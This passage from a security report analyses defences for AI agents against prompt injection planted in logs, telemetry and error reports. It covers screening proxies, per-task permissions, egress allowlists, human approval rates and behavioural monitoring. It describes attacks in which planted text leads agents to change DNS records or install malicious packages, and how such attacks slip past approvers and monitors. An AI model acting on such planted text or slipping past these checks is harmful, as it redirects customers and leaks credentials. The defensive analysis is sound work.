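The 0.1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it rests on a single blocked line. At one million log lines a day, it would mean 1,000 false blocks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 to about 5,600. If 100 of the million lines contained attacks and the proxy caught 94.5% of them, someone reviewing that day's blocks would find about 95 attacks alongside the 1,000 false blocks, or about one attack in every twelve blocked lines.

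Someone has to review the blocked lines, because the main model never sees them. If the shop discarded them, an intruder could hide a real break-in attempt from the agent by adding an obvious prompt injection to it.

Screening a million lines in one day at 14.14 seconds each would take about 164 machines like the one in the test, an Apple computer running a mid-sized open model. The shop wouldn't need that many, because the SIEM groups lines into incidents first and the agent reads only those. The comparison of delays also slightly favors the model alone, which only had to give a short verdict, while a request that passed the screening went through three full model calls.

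To reduce the delay, the researchers put a small model in front of the proxy. This cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58%. A filter that used no model caught all 50 disguised prompts with almost no overhead. However, the researchers had designed it to reverse the four disguises used in those prompts, so it would probably do worse against a new disguise.

### A permitted action on the wrong target

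Koutidis and colleagues also staged three kinds of attack against the complete system. The model proposed 41 actions from 54 alerts, and the system held all 41 for manual approval.

In the password-guessing attack, the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. When the attacker opened a remote command line, it proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field. When the attacker misused a valid account, it proposed blocking addresses four times but never proposed disabling the account.

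The researchers count both mistakes as contained. That is fair for the mistake involving the process, because the target had the wrong format and the software would have rejected it. It is generous for the one involving the account, because although blocking an address was on the list of allowed actions, the intruder could have logged in again from another address.

An attacker can also cause this kind of mistake deliberately. Planted text that blames the shop's payment provider, as in the CaMeL example, would produce a permitted action with a well-formed address, so it would pass every check in this system. Besides requiring the address to come from the firewall's own record, the shop could keep a list of addresses that the software must never block. It could also make every block expire after an hour to limit the damage when the other checks fail.

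### Permissions for each task

The closed list applies to everything the agent does, but most tasks need only part of the list. When the analyst asks for a review of last night's blocked requests, the shop could let the agent read only those records, even if the agent has tools for other work.

This is easier if the agent has its own account. IANS recommends giving each agent a separate identity with minimal permissions, so that it doesn't inherit a user's access. The shop could then block the agent from changing DNS while still allowing the analyst to do so. Cunningham (2026), writing for the security company Darktrace, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also recommends distinct identities and limited permissions in its interim guidance on agents.

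The shop could put its rules in the prompt. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SOCpilot* on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security team. Two models planned a response to each incident from a catalogue of five actions. A plan broke the rules if it included isolating or restoring a machine without evidence of approval.

| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule, with them |
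|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The rules made Claude's plans much worse, possibly because naming an action in a rule makes a model more likely to propose it.

Ordinary software then checked the plans and removed all 466 unapproved actions. Barbieri and colleagues report that the plans still covered as many of the human analysts' recorded actions as before. However, 431 of the removed actions restored a machine, which the analysts' records never included, so removing those could not have reduced the coverage. The result does show that software can enforce a rule that a model does not follow.

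SOCpilot checks a plan before an analyst reads it, and its study included no planted text. Other systems check each tool call while the agent works. Barbieri and colleagues name Progent and AgentSpec as examples. Progent generates rules about tools and their arguments (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). AgentBound sets permissions for each MCP server, and Conleash reuses an earlier approval only within fixed limits on the tool and its arguments.

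These systems depend on someone describing each tool correctly. Yan had a model sort tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and then simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. A team that uses only a few tools would do better to classify them by hand.

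Checking calls one at a time can also miss a harmful combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may be acceptable alone and still complete a workflow the user has forbidden. To catch this, the policy has to account for earlier steps, as FIDES does when it stops an agent that has read a password file from posting publicly.

### Blocking outbound connections

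Tenet recommends that companies block an agent's outbound connections unless the destination is on an approved list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet says this alone stops both the download of the attacker's package and the leak of stolen data.

How well the block works against the Sentry and Datadog attacks depends on the approved list. The package in the Sentry attack came from npm, which an agent working on JavaScript probably needs. If the organization allows npm, the package will download and run. The block would stop it from contacting the attacker's server, but the package might still be able to send secrets through another approved site, such as GitHub. A private registry containing only packages that the organization has checked would be safer, but it would mean extra work whenever a developer needed a new one.

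The block would not stop the Cloudflare attack. The agent makes the DNS change through Cloudflare, which has to be on the list for the agent to read the firewall's logs.

NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* (2026) describes a working version of such a block in its NemoClaw software. When an agent tries to reach an unlisted machine, the software stops the connection and shows an operator the destination and the program that asked for it. An approval lasts until someone destroys and recreates the agent's isolated environment, so a mistaken approval can leave a connection open for a long time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but "high-maintenance", because staff have to configure each new capability.

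### Whether people notice a bad request

IANS recommends human approval for changes to DNS, domain registration and certificates, but approval only helps if the reviewer sometimes rejects a change.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This may be sensible, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also tested people and an automated check on commands known to be dangerous. According to Hyrax's account of the results, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

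Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, which it now turns on by default for most plans, so an independent replication would be useful. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports less favorable figures from Anthropic's earlier tests, in which the check missed 17% of real actions that went too far. Anthropic warned at the time that the check could not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

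An attack through telemetry is harder to spot than an openly dangerous command, because the attacker has also shaped the explanation the person reads. The closest evidence is *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. For example, a hidden note in a CV skewed one agent's choice of candidate, and another agent recommended a malicious software package.

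With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything odd, even counting those who were unsure. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and a warning that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Overall, 2.7% correctly identified an attack. None of the technical professionals noticed the malicious package, although the groups were too small to show that expertise makes people worse at spotting attacks.

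Participants in this study were trying to finish a task, whereas an approver is at least looking at a specific request. But the interrupting warning appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product would have to detect the attack before it could warn anyone.

People also approve too much when nobody is attacking them. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary agent for a day. Those who had to decide on each action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Another group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked about.

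Security analysts may do better than these participants. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study in a working security operations centre, found that decisions about alerts depended on local knowledge, which a volunteer in an online experiment doesn't have. Still, practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) were more concerned about relying too much on a model than about hallucination, and most wanted to keep a person involved. The study proposes future timed tests of analysts with and without a model's help. Until someone runs such tests with planted text, we won't know how often the shop's analyst would catch a false repair.

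Approval requests should be more reliable if trusted software writes them instead of the agent. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when the compromised agent described the action and 98% when trusted software did. With the trusted descriptions, however, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. For a DNS change, trusted software could show the analyst the current and new addresses and state whether the new one belongs to the shop.

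Asking users for approval less often might help too. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with about 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must come from disagreements about how to do the work, but the higher rate suggests that people read a plan before answering.

Approval also doesn't cover alerts the agent dismisses. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a product that closes reported emails it classifies as harmless so that analysts don't have to review them. An attacker who gets such an agent to classify a malicious email as harmless bypasses the approval step.

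### Tenet's case for monitoring behaviour

Tenet's free tool, agent-jackstop, combines several of these controls for Cursor and Claude Code. According to Forkast, it relies mainly on a list of approved network destinations. It also requires a person to approve every command, stops programs the agent starts from reading folders that usually hold credentials, and includes the kind of warning about tool output that agents ignored in Tenet's tests. Given the evidence on approval, requiring it for every command is probably the weakest control after the warning.

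Tenet doesn't think such measures are enough. It told SC Media that "the real fix is behavioral runtime control at the agent", meaning software that watches what the agent is about to do and can stop it. A reasonable argument for this is that fixed rules can't easily tell a good package installation from a bad one. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the particular business, as Tenet's chief executive told TechSpective. A monitor could learn that the shop's agents have never changed a DNS record after reading firewall logs, and treat the first attempt as suspicious.

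Tenet's own report, quoted by IANS, describes the Cloudflare attack as involving "nothing out of behavior". If the agent does only what it normally does, a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour won't detect the attack. Tenet could reply that the sequence of steps looks unusual even though each step looks normal, or that a monitor inside the agent can see that a command first appeared in an error report. The second reply is stronger, but it depends on knowing where the command came from, which a provenance label records.

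Sequences of actions are a less reliable guide. Developers regularly ask agents to read an error and then install a package, so a monitor that stopped every such sequence would block legitimate repairs, while one that allowed them would miss Agentjacking. DNS changes are better suited to monitoring because they are rare, but that also means requiring approval for all of them adds little work.

The public evidence for Tenet's product is thin. In a Business Wire press release, Tenet reports that the product blocked more than ten attempted attacks at one large company in the legal sector over six months. That count doesn't show how many attacks got through or how often the product interrupted real work. Anthropic's results are better evidence that software can judge an agent's actions as they happen, but the published summaries don't give separate results for commands that looked like sensible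 repairs.

Monitoring is still useful as a second layer, especially for coding agents, whose work is too varied for a fixed list of permitted actions. It would also leave a record for investigators. For the shop's log-reading agent, removing permission to edit DNS is easier and more reliable than monitoring.

### What a delay costs

In the staged attacks, the system that Koutidis and colleagues built took between 19 and 58 seconds to turn an alert into a proposed action. That delay hardly matters for most incidents. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes another alert-sorting system, cites an IBM average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. But some attacks are much faster than that average, and an intruder may take what they want within minutes. Koutidis and colleagues also rule out using their proxy for tasks such as checking logins, where a customer would be waiting.

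A person adds a much longer delay, particularly at night. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a request is to be bad (*p*), how often the approver catches a bad one (*q*), the harm it would do (*H*), and the cost of the delay and the approver's time (*c*). Approval pays for itself when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

An approver who misses most attacks can still be worth having when the possible harm is large enough. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad and the analyst catches 14% of those, about the rate in Anthropic's comparison. If a malicious DNS change would cost the shop $1 million, asking the analyst to approve each change saves $140 on average. If a wrongly blocked address would cost $5,000, asking saves only 70 cents, which is less than the analyst's time costs.

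The same figures are a reason not to ask the analyst about every action. If requests to block addresses wear her down until she catches only 5% of bad requests, the value of asking about a DNS change falls from $140 to $50. The shop should ask her only about the few actions that could do serious damage.

| Action | Harm if planted text causes it | Cost of waiting | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
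| Search the logs | A misleading report | Slower investigations | Read-only access |
| Block an address for an hour | Some customers or a supplier lose access | The attack continues | Automatic, with a list of protected addresses |
| Isolate a laptop | One employee can't work | An intruder may reach other machines | Automatic, with a limit on how many at once |
| Install a package | Stolen credentials | A slower repair | A machine with no secrets and few outbound connections |
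| Change a DNS record | Customers and email go to the attacker | Usually small | Approval by a person who sees the old and new addresses |

At three in the morning, when nobody is at work, the agent could still isolate a laptop that seemed to be under attack, and the analyst could reconnect it at eight if the alarm was false. A DNS change can nearly always wait until morning. If a faulty DNS record has taken the site down, the shop can phone someone, who should look up the correct address in the shop's own records instead of relying on the agent's report.
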